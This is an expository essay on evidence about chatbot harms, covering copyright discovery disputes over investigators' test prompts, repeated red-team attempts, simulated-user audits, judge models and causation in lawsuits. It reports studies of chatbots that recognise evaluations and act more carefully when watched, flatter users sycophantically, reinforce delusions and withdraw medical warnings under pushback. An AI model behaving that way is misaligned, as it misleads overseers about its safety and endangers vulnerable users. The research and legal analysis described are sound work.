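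Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted only the test prompts that resembled real use. A Reddit user had asked for "vector art" in August 2022 and got iStock watermarks, and another user had used the words "news photo" in a prompt for a picture of Donald Trump behind bars. She rejected the prompts copied from Getty captions after seeing a sample of 10,000 real prompts, drawn under a protocol that both sides had agreed on. Only one prompt in the sample, "a flower in the middle of the desert", matched five or more words of a Getty caption.

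| Version | Getty's experiments | Evidence from real users | Finding about UK users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 | 57 images with watermarks | Online posts, complaints and Stability's own admissions | At least one Getty and one iStock watermark for each version |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | 38 images, all with Getty watermarks | Online posts with Getty watermarks | At least one Getty watermark for each version; iStock not proved |
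| XL and 1.6 | None in 2,600 attempts; four images in separate experiments | None after release | Not proved |

None of the real users in the evidence was known to be in the UK, but the judge saw no reason to think the models behaved differently there. For the newer versions, internal messages showed that Stability had worked on removing watermarked images from the training data, and Getty had found no complaints online despite a serious search. The four images from separate experiments didn't help Getty, because three came from copied or reworded captions and the fourth came from a prompt that included the words "Getty Images", which Getty had agreed not to rely on.

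The judge's conclusion about the newer models was reasonable because Getty had the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that those models never produce watermarks. Finding none in 2,600 attempts is compatible with a rate of about 1 in 870 for prompts of that kind. Users generate many millions of images, so even a rate of one in a million would probably meet the threshold of one.

Getty could have looked for better evidence in the more than 243 million images that Stability held from users of one of its services. Stability's lawyers said that transferring them all would take 472 hours and that storing them would be very expensive, and Getty dropped its request for them. But a random sample of 3 million images would have taken only about six hours to transfer at the same speed. If one image in a million had a watermark, the sample would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. The judge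 noted that Getty could have analyzed or sampled this material, and she refused to excuse the gap in its evidence.

### The failed prompts in *Concord v. Anthropic*

The music publishers suing Anthropic also used investigators, who prompted Claude for song lyrics. Anthropic wanted to see the prompts that failed as well as those that worked.

American courts had been protecting such prompts. In a 2024 case, authors suing OpenAI showed the court summaries of their books that ChatGPT had written on request. Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) explains that the court refused to make them hand over the unsuccessful tests. The court treated the prompts as work product, material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit and can usually keep from the other side, because the prompts could reveal the lawyers' thinking.

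Judge van Keulen at first followed that decision. But the publishers planned to argue that Claude's guardrails had failed when their investigators tested them, so in October 2025 she ordered the publishers to disclose how many of the investigators' prompts had succeeded and how many had not. The order also covered any of the publishers' prompts that had ended up in the random sample of 5 million records, where they could be mistaken for ordinary use.

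In December the judge went further and ordered the publishers to produce every prompt and output, successful or not, that investigators and client witnesses had used after the suit was filed. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production* (2026) reports that the publishers' witnesses were going to testify that they had obtained lyrics after the suit began with prompts that "anyone could do". The judge decided that Anthropic couldn't test this claim without seeing the failures, because the successful prompts might look simple but investigators might have found them only after many attempts to get around the guardrails.

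The order did not require disclosure of every prompt. According to Cox and Dabdoub (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking.'*, prompts written by lawyers had to be disclosed if a lawyer had given them to an investigator or client witness to use, but stayed protected if no such witness had used them. Prompts from the investigation before the lawsuit also stayed secret, because the publishers intended to use that investigation mainly to show that Claude was easy to use and that Anthropic had infringed willfully. Anthropic got only statistics about those prompts. The judge wanted separate counts for lyrics, disputed results such as lyrics Claude had made up, refusals by the guardrails, and other harmless answers.

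Another federal court in California reached a different result in June 2026, when the image generator Midjourney asked Disney for all the prompts Disney's lawyers had tried before suing. According to *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026), the court protected the prompts that Disney hadn't used in its complaint, reasoning that they were a tiny number compared with the tens of millions of prompts from Midjourney's subscribers, which the parties were preparing to sample. The two decisions are still fairly consistent, because both protect prompts from before a lawsuit, and Disney wasn't asking the court to rely on testimony about how easily its investigators had succeeded. But a court without a sample of real use should be much more interested in the failed prompts, because nothing else will show how hard the testers had to try.

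### One hit in ten, or one in ten thousand

Suppose two investigators each show a court one dangerous answer from a chatbot. The first got one such answer in 10 tries, and the second got one in 10,000. The exhibits look the same, but the estimated rates are 10% and 0.01%. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.3% to 45% for the first and 0.00025% to 0.056% for the second, so they don't overlap.

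An investigator who can keep trying will almost always get a dangerous answer eventually. If a prompt produces one in every 10,000 tries on average, 30,000 tries have a 95% chance of producing at least one. So a court can infer very little about the rate from a single exhibit unless the investigator also discloses the number of tries.

A company that runs five sets of safety tests and publishes only the best result gives the public too favorable a picture, even if every published number is correct. Researchers who look for disparities may be tempted to report selectively too. If they test 20 features that make no difference, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent disparity. Harvey and colleagues applied a statistical correction for this when they compared dialects.

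Testers can prevent most of these problems by writing a protocol before they send the first prompt. It should list the prompts, the accounts and the number of runs, define a harmful answer, and specify when the test will stop. If they publish the protocol immediately, the company might adjust its chatbot to pass, so testers could instead leave a dated copy with someone independent. In a lawsuit, the two sides can agree on a protocol, which makes later objections to it less convincing. Getty argued at the end of its trial that the sample of 10,000 prompts was too small, but the judge gave this little weight because Getty had accepted the sample's design.

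Testers should keep a record of every attempt, with its time, account, settings and model version. Copied answers can be incomplete. When Pu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT, the copy button left out a short preamble that users saw before the answer, so the researchers had to select the full text by hand. Cox and Dabdoub advise lawyers to decide at the start whether they will ever use their tests as evidence, and not to build a case on the tests if they can't show that the record is complete.

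Keeping complete records doesn't make a tester's prompts realistic. Testers can take prompts from public collections of real conversations, although the people in those collections may not be typical. They can also combine their own success rate with a single number that the company would have to disclose, the share of real prompts that contain a certain phrase. Suppose that "vector art" appears in 1 of every 1,000 real prompts and that half the images from a random selection of those prompts have a watermark. If each prompt produces the same number of images, those prompts alone would put watermarks on 1 in 2,000 of all images. The overall rate would be at least that high, since other prompts may produce watermarks too.

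### When one hit is enough

People who test chatbots for dangerous abilities can reply that they don't need a rate, because one genuine example proves that a model has the ability, whether it took one try or 10,000. An evaluator learns something important from a single answer if it contains working instructions for a biological weapon.

The number of tries still matters for deciding what to do about a failure, but how much it matters depends on who would be trying. A patient with a sudden headache asks once or twice, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 leaves that patient at fairly low risk. Somebody who wants the weapon can have a program ask 30,000 times, so the same rate would hardly stop them, provided that they can recognize the right answer and the company doesn't block the account first.

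Even a single harmful reply needs a full record of the conversation that led to it, because a tester can tell a chatbot to repeat a dangerous sentence word for word. A screenshot of the reply alone would look like the chatbot's own advice.

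## Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

Few testers have time to type thousands of hour-long conversations, so researchers increasingly have a second language model play the user. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human AI systems* cites reviews showing that most safety evaluations still score single answers to prompts that researchers wrote. A simulated user can instead reply to what the chatbot wrote and continue for as many turns as the researchers want. No one is hurt if the chatbot gives it bad advice about a brain bleed, but a simulated user may not behave the way a real patient would.

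### How a simulation is built

Researchers start with a persona and a goal. For the sudden headache, the persona might be a 45-year-old teacher with a history of migraine who wants to avoid a night in the emergency department, and who mentions a stiff neck only if the chatbot asks. A language model receives this description and writes the user's opening message. The chatbot under test and the user model then take turns until the user model ends the conversation or they reach a limit. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript against written criteria, such as whether the chatbot recommended emergency care.

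The instructions given to the user model greatly affect how simulated users behave. In early versions of *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of chatbots' behavior in mental health conversations, the simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers then told the simulated users to leave when they expected nothing more of use from the chatbot, and many conversations ended in apparent frustration.

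Longer conversations can reveal failures that a single prompt would miss. *SIM-UT* (2026) connected simulated patients to medical chatbots through WhatsApp, which required only a phone number. In one conversation, a chatbot correctly told the simulated user to seek emergency care, but withdrew the warning after the user played down the symptom without adding any medical information.

Researchers can also run the same persona hundreds of times, or give two copies of it different stored memories and compare the results. In principle, a simulated user could come back every day for a month while the chatbot's memory of it grew. The two large simulations described next included only one conversation per user, so they don't show the effect of a month of stored memories.

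### Simulated users in distress

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated people whose distress is tied to a delusion. They had a model write 30 personas based on 40 documented cases. The personas' delusions involved a conscious AI, emotional dependence on an AI, or a spiritual mission. Each persona had a control version with the same distress but no delusion. Each conversation lasted 16 turns, starting casually and ending with four turns in which the user mentioned self-harm or harming others. The researchers generated 4,200 conversations with six models.

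When the user was delusional, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 supported the false belief in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. Delusions also made some models less likely to direct users to help. In the four most dangerous turns, OLMo 3, a small model, directed users to help in 37% of its replies to those without a delusion and 8% to those with one. This doesn't seem to be because the models failed to detect the distress. When the researchers had them assess it before replying, they rated it as moderate in at least 88% of these turns, even when the user was delusional.

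The control versions make this good evidence that delusions affect how these models respond, for the same reason that a paired test of two accounts is good evidence of a disparity. But the researchers made every simulated user in that group delusional, so 41% isn't the share of Llama's real users who have a delusion confirmed.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) created 30 profiles of simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and depression, with six intentions, such as seeking permission to do something risky. Each profile was run three times with each of nine chatbots. A judge model scored the chatbots' behavior from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 1 and GPT-5 about 3, while Grok 4 had the worst score. The chatbots' behavior generally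 got worse as conversations went on.

They also ran an experiment that would be unethical with patients. They went back to the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, replaced it with a safer one, and continued from there. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's scores were about 0.4 points lower than in the original version, so a single bad reply can make later replies worse.

These results are even less suitable for estimating prevalence because the researchers instructed the simulated users to try to make the chatbot fail. Each conversation ended as soon as the user model judged the attempt successful.

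Researchers can also study long conversations without simulating the user. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected chat histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They gave newer models 589 excerpts and generated one new reply to each message the real user had written, returning to the original transcript after each one. When they added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%.

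Their results also show how selecting bad conversations can exaggerate progress. In the original transcripts, 86% of replies showed delusion-related behavior. GPT-4o had written most of those replies, but when the researchers ran it again on the same excerpts, the figure was 50%. They had chosen excerpts in which something had gone wrong, partly by chance. A company that compared its new model with the original transcripts could therefore report a large improvement even if the new model were no better than the old one.

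### The same task with real people

The most direct way to check a simulation is to give people the same task. Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, started from a customer service test that normally uses simulated customers. They had 451 people work through its 165 airline and retail tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The figures for messages below come from GPT-4o as the customer:

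| Measure | Real people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Medical: user named a relevant condition | Under 34.5% | 60.7% |
| Medical: user chose the right course of action | Under 44.2% | 57.3% |
| Customer service: short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Customer service: polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Customer service: messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Customer service: messages that change strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |
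| Customer service: tasks the AI agent completed | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |

Simulated customers make the agent's job easier in two ways. They often supply a full name, email address and order number straight away, while a real customer might begin by asking for help with a return. They also tended to suggest another approach in situations where real customers complained.

The same habits could make a medical chatbot look safer than it is. Real participants often left out important symptoms, but a simulated patient has the whole case in its instructions and may recite it. The *SIM-UT* chatbot withdrew its warning only after the user resisted, so a simulated user who politely accepts good advice would not trigger that failure.

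Bean and colleagues compared simulated and real patients' scores across scenarios. For choosing a course of action, when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real patients scored only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. The simulation therefore couldn't show which scenarios would go badly for real people, and subtracting a constant, such as 15 points, from the simulated scores wouldn't fix this.

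In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, all ten simulated patients got the course of action right or all ten got it wrong, so the 300 conversations gave little more information than 30 independent ones would have.

A simulator can also represent some groups better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in four countries complete 18 of the retail tasks, chosen so that the agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers. Its success rate with American participants was fairly close, at 45%, but it was 51% with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American English. Among African American English speakers aged 55 and over, it was 33%. The simulation would not have revealed this disparity, because the simulated customers had no dialect or age.

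Giving the simulator a demographic identity may not solve the problem. Seshadri and colleagues note that earlier attempts to make models answer as members of a group had mixed results and sometimes relied on harmful stereotypes.

The average also hid errors in both directions. The agent succeeded with 31% of the Americans on tasks where it had failed with all five simulated customers, but with only 39% on tasks where it had succeeded with three out of five. Part of the first gap is probably due to chance. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks in the hardest group were probably easier than they looked.

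Most of the simulators in these studies are now old. Newer models may do better, but Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models weren't reliably more lifelike. On their 100-point index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76, while one group of people compared with another scored about 93. When they told GPT-5 mini how real customers differ from simulated ones, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 71 to 65.

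### Reweighting the personas

Even if every simulated user were realistic, the mix of users could be wrong. Researchers often give each persona the same number of conversations, although some kinds of user are much rarer than others. They can correct for this as in stratified sampling, by weighting each persona's failure rate by its share of real traffic:

$$\text{estimated rate} = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

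Here $r_k$ is the failure rate for persona $k$, and $w_k$ is the share of real conversations that come from users like that.

Suppose half the simulated users have the stored note from the earlier migraine example. A simple average would then put the rate of dangerous reassurance at about 0.25%. Weighting the two groups by their real shares, 1% with the note and 99% without it, gives the correct rate of 0.01%.

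This works because the company can count how many users have the note. It fails when the trait that matters isn't in the data. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chatbot wrongly reassures users in 1% of conversations where they play down their symptoms and in 0.01% of other conversations. Real users play down their symptoms in 30% of conversations, but simulated users do so in only 5%, whatever their age, sex or medical history. The simulation gives a rate of 0.06%, while the true rate is 0.31%. Adjusting the mix of ages, sexes and medical histories leaves the estimate at 0.06%, because simulated users in every group play down their symptoms too rarely.

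*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found large gaps between simulated and real users in coding and writing tasks. The simulators did things that real users rarely do and left out things that real users do. If no simulated user ever plays down a symptom, reweighting the simulated conversations can't add that behavior. Combining simulators that behave differently produced a closer match to real users than either one alone.

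Researchers can sometimes measure a previously unobserved trait. For example, a company could have people read a random sample of its logs and count how often users play down a symptom they had earlier described as more serious. But these readers may be unable to tell from a log that a user is 13 or has a stiff neck they never mentioned. In such cases, researchers can give a range instead of a single estimate. If between 0% and 50% of users might play down their symptoms, the rate in this example is between 0.01% and 0.5%.

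Matching a simulated user to one real person doesn't solve this either. *AI Psychosis* (2026) built each simulated user from one person's Reddit posts, then checked whether its language was more like that person's than a random user's. A simulation could pass this test and still respond to a chatbot quite differently from the person it imitates, since the posts weren't replies to a chatbot.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

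Cha makes a more basic objection to simulated audits of personalized systems. Cha argues that auditors make three mistaken assumptions about what Cha calls experiential harms, which users can recognize and report as upsetting.

The first assumption is that auditors can specify harms without observing real interactions. An auditor who writes the personas and scoring criteria decides in advance what can go wrong, and can miss harms that arise only as a system adapts to a particular person. The second is that harm is uniform within a group. One person may find an answer considerate while another person of the same ethnicity finds it insulting. The third is that harm doesn't change over time. Someone who enjoys getting recipes from their own culture may later realize that the chatbot keeps reducing them to their ethnicity, even though its answers haven't changed.

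Cha also rejects the idea that better personalization would solve this by learning what bothers each user. People whose views differ from the system's defaults would have to correct it more often and reveal more about themselves, so minorities would bear most of the burden. Cha would rather let users flag harmful moments as they happen, explain them if they wish, and accept or reject descriptions written by others with similar experiences.

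The best reply is that many serious harms don't depend on how the user interprets the output. Advice to stay home is dangerous for someone with a blood clot in the lung, even if they find it comforting. Cha accepts that people broadly agree about some harms, such as slurs, and doesn't focus on those. Relying on users' reports would also miss harmful outputs that users like. In Anthropic's study of disempowerment, users tended to rate the worrying conversations more favorably than others. And reports from only the people who chose to flag something can't show how often harm occurs.

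Cha cites Wang and colleagues as evidence that stateless tests miss personalized behavior. Their experiments support this, but unlike Cha, they conclude that researchers should use more simulated users and calibrate them against real ones. They asked GPT-4o mini 514 exam questions after giving it histories from ten simulated users. On 23% of the questions, at least one of its answers hadn't appeared in ten stateless runs. Some of those answers must be due to chance, because another ten stateless runs would also have produced a few new ones. But the simulations were cheap to run and found answers that the standard stateless test had missed.

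Cha's argument is strongest for insults, stereotypes and other harms that depend on how someone reads an answer. A simulation can vary people within a group and let them change over time, but only in ways its designers thought of. Simulation works better for dangerous medical advice, because doctors can define what counts as dangerous without knowing how the user felt.

### When the judge disagrees with people

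Evidence about judge models fits this distinction. Aquilina and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.82 on safety questions, such as whether the chatbot directed the user to help, but only 0.31 to 0.55 on empathy. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four judge models could predict which outputs of a personalized research tool its users had disliked. None did better than always guessing the more common answer.

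Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 overrated the quality of conversations, scoring how human the agent seemed too high by 55% of the rating scale, but was slightly too strict in judging whether the agent had completed the task. The test's automatic scoring did no better, since people judged 71% of the conversations it had marked as failures to be successful.

The judge used by Moore and colleagues matched human labels 77.9% of the time. Its false alarms and misses partly cancel, so its estimated rates are off by less than 22 percentage points. An earlier study set the judge's cutoffs to avoid false alarms, so it probably misses more harmful replies than it wrongly flags harmless ones.

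People also disagree with one another, which makes it hard to say how accurate a judge is. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 clinicians rate replies from their simulations. The judge's scores correlated with one clinician's at 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two clinicians. So the judge is about as good as one more clinician, but one clinician is not a reliable standard. From their figures, a single clinician's rating has a reliability of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average of five clinicians' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.7. If a lot depends on the result, researchers should compare the judge with a panel.

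A judge might also favor models made by the same company. Weilnhammer and colleagues used Claude models both to play the users and to score the chatbots, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out safest. When they retested it with GPT-5 in both roles, its score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 (higher is less safe). They argue that this is still better than the 3.0 that GPT-5 received in the main test. But the two scores aren't directly comparable, because Claude models gave the 3.0 and GPT-5 gave the 1.9. A fair check would have GPT-5 score both chatbots.

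### When the model recognizes a test

A chatbot that behaves more carefully during tests will look safer than it is, and running more tests won't correct the error. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from an OpenAI evaluation or from real use. GPT-5.2 labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of traditional evaluation, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file with a telltale name often revealed that a transcript came from a test.

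Even without being asked, GPT-5.2 sometimes explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated. A model that can recognize a test when asked may not do this. GPT-5.2 did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. This reasoning was also more likely to affect its behavior in the tests.

None of those tests used simulated patients, so the figures don't show how often a chatbot would recognize one. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case in which a chatbot identified its user as part of an audit, and clinicians rated only 1% of the exchanges as clearly artificial. This is mildly reassuring, but a chatbot can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, and it may detect patterns a clinician would overlook.

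Using the beginnings of real conversations largely avoids the problem. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new replies to real users' messages, all three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

### Simulations as expert evidence

In a US federal court, an expert would have to present these results, and the judge would first decide whether the jury could hear them. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering the expert has to show that the testimony probably rests on enough data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method, its known or potential error rate, and whether other experts accept it. The evidence also has to help the jury decide the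 facts in dispute.

A simulation is most likely to mislead a court about the error rate. In the example of users who play down their symptoms, 100,000 simulated conversations would produce about 60 dangerous answers. The expert could correctly calculate a rate of 0.06%, with a margin of error of ±25% of that rate, but the true rate is five times as high. The margin covers only chance variation within the simulation, so the court also needs to know how far the simulated users and the judge model differ from people.

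Experts could cite the comparisons by Bean and colleagues or by Zhou and colleagues, but those studies measured errors on other tasks and with other models. The error in simulating customers who return shoes is weak evidence of the error in simulating patients who describe chest pain. The opposing side would cite the same studies to argue that simulations don't predict what people do.

Whether simulated users can stand in for real ones depends on what the expert wants to prove. A single dangerous answer in a simulation can support a claim that the chatbot is capable of giving one, because the transcript shows what it wrote. Simulations can also support a comparison between two designs if the same simulated users tried both, since some of their peculiarities will affect both results equally. To support a claim about how common dangerous answers are among real users, the expert needs evidence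 that the simulated users resemble them.

*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) suggests how a judge might treat an expert without such evidence. An electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice given massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony because the gap between the data and the conclusion was too great. Simulated users are a bit like those mice in that they can show that harm is possible, but an expert needs further evidence to estimate how much of it happens to people.

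### Checking the simulation against reality

As a fairly cheap way to start, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare many chatbots, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, including easy and hard ones, and reporting whether the main conclusions still hold. Researchers should use one set of human conversations to improve the simulator and a different set to test it. Otherwise the simulator may only have learned to imitate the people in the first set.

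Researchers should also use more than one model to play the user. Seshadri and colleagues found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer raised the same agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. If a result changes with the simulator, researchers can't yet attribute it to the chatbot. Getting the same result with several simulators is better evidence, although all of them could be more polite than real users.

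The most convincing test is to predict a rate and then check the prediction against real use. Williams and colleagues did this for 20 kinds of misbehavior, including deceiving users about tool use. They took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and used a judge model to count the failures. After the new model's release, they applied the same judge to its real conversations.

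Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the later rate, but the worst was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming that each rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall, because many rates barely changed. When a misbehavior's rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

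An evaluator could use this record to set a safety margin. If a company can accept 1 dangerous answer in 20,000 and forecasts are often wrong by a factor of five, the forecast should be no higher than 1 in 100,000. That margin still wouldn't protect against an error as large as the worst one in the record.

This kind of check tests the simulated conversations but not the judge that grades them. If the judge misses half of all failures both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the true failure rate is twice as high as predicted. To check forecasts of dangerous medical advice, doctors would therefore need to read a random sample of the real conversations without knowing what the simulation had predicted. The method also generated only one new reply per conversation, so researchers would have to separately test forecasts based on simulated users who talk for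 16 turns.

Outsiders can make similar forecasts without a company's logs. When Williams and colleagues started from WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they started from recent private conversations. They could calculate those errors only because they worked at OpenAI and had the real rates. To check their forecasts, outside researchers would need the company to publish its rates or let an auditor compare those rates with forecasts made in advance.

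## How can outputs be shown to have caused injury?

A chatbot's rate of dangerous answers doesn't show how many people those answers injure. Courts distinguish between general causation, which means that a system can cause a certain kind of injury, and specific causation, which means that it caused a particular person's injury.

Suppose a million people use a chatbot for a year, and 2.6 in every thousand have a psychiatric emergency. Among a million similar people who don't use it, the rate is 2.0 per thousand (all the numbers are invented). The users had 2,600 emergencies instead of the expected 2,000. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 470 to 730, so chance can't explain it. If the two groups really are alike, this is good evidence of general causation. The attributable fraction is:

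$$\frac{2.6-2.0}{2.6} \approx 23\%$$

If a court knows nothing else about the 2,600 injured users, the probability that the chatbot caused any given user's emergency is 23%. Each of them would therefore lose an individual lawsuit, even though the chatbot injured about 600 of them. As with the customers of the Self-Dealing Chatbot, statistics can show the harm only in the group.

### Doubling the risk

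The relative risk, which is the users' rate divided by the comparison group's rate, is 1.3 here. The attributable fraction equals the relative risk minus one, divided by the relative risk, so it exceeds 50% only when the relative risk is above 2. Some US courts require a relative risk above 2 to prove specific causation with statistics. In *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about a nerve disorder that some people developed after a swine flu vaccination, the judge reasoned that if vaccination more than doubled the risk, it had probably caused any given case that began in the relevant period. The legal blog Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* collects this and similar rulings. The chatbot users' rate would have to exceed 4.0 per thousand for their relative risk to be above 2.

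Regulators don't have to meet this threshold. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014) quotes Judge Jack Weinstein's view that an agency may restrict a toxic substance even when the probability of a causal relationship is very low. A relative risk of 1.3 could therefore justify a safety rule even if it is too low for any user to win a lawsuit.

Critics of the doubling rule point out that an average can hide very different individual risks, as it did for the retirees in the brokerage example. Suppose 50,000 of the million users have a history of mania, and the chatbot raises the number of emergencies among them from 200 to 700. Among the other 950,000, it raises the number from 1,800 to 1,900. The total is still 2,600, but the attributable fraction is 71% in the first group and 5% in the second. A court that followed the doubling rule could compensate all 700 injured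 users with a history of mania, including the 200 who would have had an emergency anyway.

Tortini objects that this criticism, taken at face value, would stop courts from ever inferring specific causation from statistics alone. Researchers can study the subgroup instead, and Tortini would leave the burden of proof on the plaintiff. That burden is reasonable when anyone can study the subgroup, as with smokers. It is harder for chatbot users to meet, because the company may be the only one that knows which users have which stored memories.

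The attributable fraction also counts only the net increase. A chatbot might cause 1,000 emergencies and prevent 400 others by persuading people to get help in time. The total would again be 2,600, but the chatbot would have caused 38% of them. The statistics are the same in both cases, so 23% is a lower limit on the share the chatbot caused.

The epidemiology chapter of the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011), a guide for US judges, raises a further problem with timing. Suppose a chatbot brings on a psychotic episode at 20 that would otherwise have come at 22. A study that counts everyone who has had an episode by 30 would find a relative risk of 1, although the user lost two healthy years. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) answers that researchers can calculate the relative risk within specific periods after the first exposure.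 This works if they know when each person started using the chatbot and when the illness began.

Statistics are rarely the only evidence about one person, and many chatbot users have a dated record of their exposure, which people exposed to a chemical lack. Before anyone reads the log, the odds that the chatbot caused a given emergency are 600 to 2,000, or 0.3. Suppose the log shows that the chatbot urged the user to stop taking medication a week before the emergency, and such messages are ten times as common in the emergencies that the chatbot caused as in the others. The odds then rise to 3, a probability of 75%. If the messages are only twice as common, the probability is 38% and the user still loses. The log can decide the case, but an expert has to know how often similar messages appear in the logs of people who would have become ill anyway.

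### When distress comes first

These calculations assume that users and non-users are otherwise alike, but distress may lead some people to use a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone. A tenth of the population is in distress, and half of those people use the chatbot heavily, compared with a tenth of everyone else. Distressed people have 10 emergencies per thousand a year, and other people have 1. Heavy users will have 4.2 per thousand, and the rest of the population 1.5. The relative risk is 2.8, so a harmless chatbot would pass the doubling test.

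*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Those who talked to it more were lonelier at the end, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. But because participants chose how much longer to talk, these results don't establish that talking more caused the differences. Someone who loses a job in the second week, for example, may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more.

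Following people for longer helps to establish whether the chatbot use or the harm came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. It concluded that sustained companionship with AI predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. Only 439 of the users answered the second survey. The paper corrected for this statistically, but the correction depends on assumptions about why the others didn't answer. An event between the two surveys, such as a divorce, could also have both lowered someone's well-being and led them to use the chatbot more.

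### Why random assignment works for varied answers

Random assignment solves reverse causation because chance decides who gets which system, regardless of the state people are in. It also makes the variation between answers much less of an obstacle. Everyone assigned to a chatbot receives answers drawn from its output distributions for their own questions, history and memories. A few may get dangerous answers, others good advice, and most something in between. The difference in injury rates between the groups is the average effect of all those answers. Researchers can calculate it without reading any answers or deciding which ones were harmful.

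The disadvantage is that the result doesn't show which answers did the damage. The result also depends on what the other group receives. Comparing users with a group that has no chatbot measures the system's overall effect. Comparing them with a group that has a safer chatbot measures the harm a better design would have prevented, which may be closer to what a plaintiff has to prove.

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, everyone used ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. But the main analysis adjusted for daily usage, which was partly a result of the assignment because voice users talked for longer. Adjusting for such a variable can distort a randomized comparison. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely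 and socialized less, but the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users, vary the chatbot's behavior directly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. People who talked to the sycophantic model were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more.

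*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) extended such conversations over three weeks. People who used a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used a neutral one, although both groups spent about the same amount of time with others. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were also almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends or family.

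In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activations to make it act more or less like a friend. People who talked to the friendlier versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in AI companionship afterwards, but their emotional and social health was no better or worse.

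Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who enjoyed the chatbot less over the month but felt sadder about parting from it. They estimate that the friendlier versions produced one extra person with this pattern for every 23 users. They call the pattern a signal of dependency, but it isn't a medical diagnosis, and a court might not consider it an injury. The trial also randomly gave some participants a model that remembered earlier conversations. These participants noticed the difference, but memory had little effect on most outcomes. This is useful evidence about personalization, but the trial tested only a month of short chats, which is very different from years of stored memories.

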